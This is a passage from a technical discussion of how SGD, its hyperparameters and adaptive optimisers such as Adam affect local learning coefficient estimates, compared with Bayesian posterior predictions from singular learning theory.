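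For their most direct comparison of SGD with the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points. They approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often each method ended up in each cluster. SGD's solutions were concentrated at low estimates of the local learning coefficient, and SGD ended up in one cluster more often than SGLD did. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

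They chose $\xi$ by checking how well the theoretical distribution matched the SGD runs at different values, so the agreement is partly the result of fitting. They also state that the diffusion coefficient is higher where the LLC is lower, but with $d_s$ fixed, that is true only if $\xi$ is greater than 1. At the value they chose, $\xi=0.5$, the coefficient rises with the LLC. For instance, when $\lambda/d_s$ goes from 1.5 to 2, $D$ goes from 2 to 4.

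The account also conflicts with the exact results for symmetric models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the diffusion as equal in all directions. In the experiment by Ziyin and colleagues, noise of that kind made gradient descent drift along the valley, while SGD's own noise did not. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also assume large batches, which reduces the conflict because balancing is then slow. Raising the temperature always spreads out a tempered posterior, but in the two-layer model of Ziyin and colleagues, the variance of the weights falls to zero as the noise approaches the level at which learning fails.

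### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

The settings of SGD affect the LLC estimate. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and varied one setting at a time. One of these settings was momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of the previous ones.

| Setting varied | Range | Other settings | Training steps |
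|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC estimate and raised accuracy on test images. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimate. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Lau and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds. Learning rate and batch size had much the same effects when they added momentum.

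Part of the learning-rate effect may arise because a higher learning rate amounts to longer training. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the learning rate summed over training was 40 times larger at 0.2 than at 0.005. Longer training doesn't explain the effect of batch size, because the networks with the smallest batches saw each of the 50,000 training images only 32 times, while those with the largest saw each about 2,000 times.

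As in modular addition, the estimates may also reflect curvature, because at these sampler settings a direction contributes fully to the estimate only if the second derivative of the loss along it is well above about 0.4. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the second derivative in any direction exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 400 at the lowest learning rate and 10 at the highest. High learning rates therefore exclude sharply curved minima, which could lower the estimate even if the exact LLC stayed the same.

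The main difficulty for prediction is that the posterior depends on the architecture, the data and the prior, but not on the batch size. If networks that differ only in batch size reach solutions with different LLCs, one posterior can't describe all of them. A prediction that leaves out the optimiser can at best identify what these networks have in common.

A tempered posterior could in principle account for the optimiser's effect through its temperature. All three changes increase SGD's noise, which would correspond to a higher temperature. A higher temperature acts like a smaller dataset, so when a more accurate solution has a higher LLC, it favours the solution with the lower LLC. This matches the direction of the results. But most of the runs reached almost the same training loss, and between solutions with equal loss, a higher temperature weakens the posterior's preference for a low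 LLC. The explanation therefore depends on small remaining differences in loss.

Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise the local free energy instead of the loss alone. They trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits, 80 times with each optimiser. Both gave LLC estimates of around 1,000, but entropy-SGD's were lower. Ordinary SGD therefore doesn't minimise the free energy as far as possible, although entropy-SGD may have benefited from the extra gradient calculations it makes at each step.

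The LLC estimates varied little between runs of the same optimiser, which partly addresses the concern that a training run follows only one path. A single run may have a representative LLC, but its solution needn't be representative, since networks trained on the same data in the bracket task learned different rules.

### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Many developers train transformers with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Lau and colleagues used AdamW, a version with weight decay, to train ten small language models from different seeds, and the final LLC estimates were very similar. They didn't compare these models with others trained by SGD, so the result shows only that the estimate is repeatable. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory doesn't explicitly cover Adam, because its spectral dimension can change during training.

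Levine is more optimistic about a connection, citing Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But this derivation doesn't guarantee that the algorithms learn solutions in the same order.

Suppose a small linear network has to learn two directions with singular values 1 and 0.25, using a separate pair of weights for each, and all four weights start at 0.001. Ordinary gradient descent takes about 3.6 times as long to learn half of the weaker direction as half of the stronger one. The posterior also includes the stronger direction first. Adam can change this order. It normally keeps running averages of the gradients, but with this averaging switched off, it moves every weight by the same fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient.

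With sign-based steps of 0.001, all four weights grow at the same speed. The weaker direction needs weights of only 0.5, so the network learns it in about 500 steps. By then it has learned only a quarter of the stronger direction, which takes about 1,000 steps. Adam's averaging would give different numbers, but the example shows that changing the optimiser can reverse the order of learning while the data, the loss and every learning coefficient stay the same.
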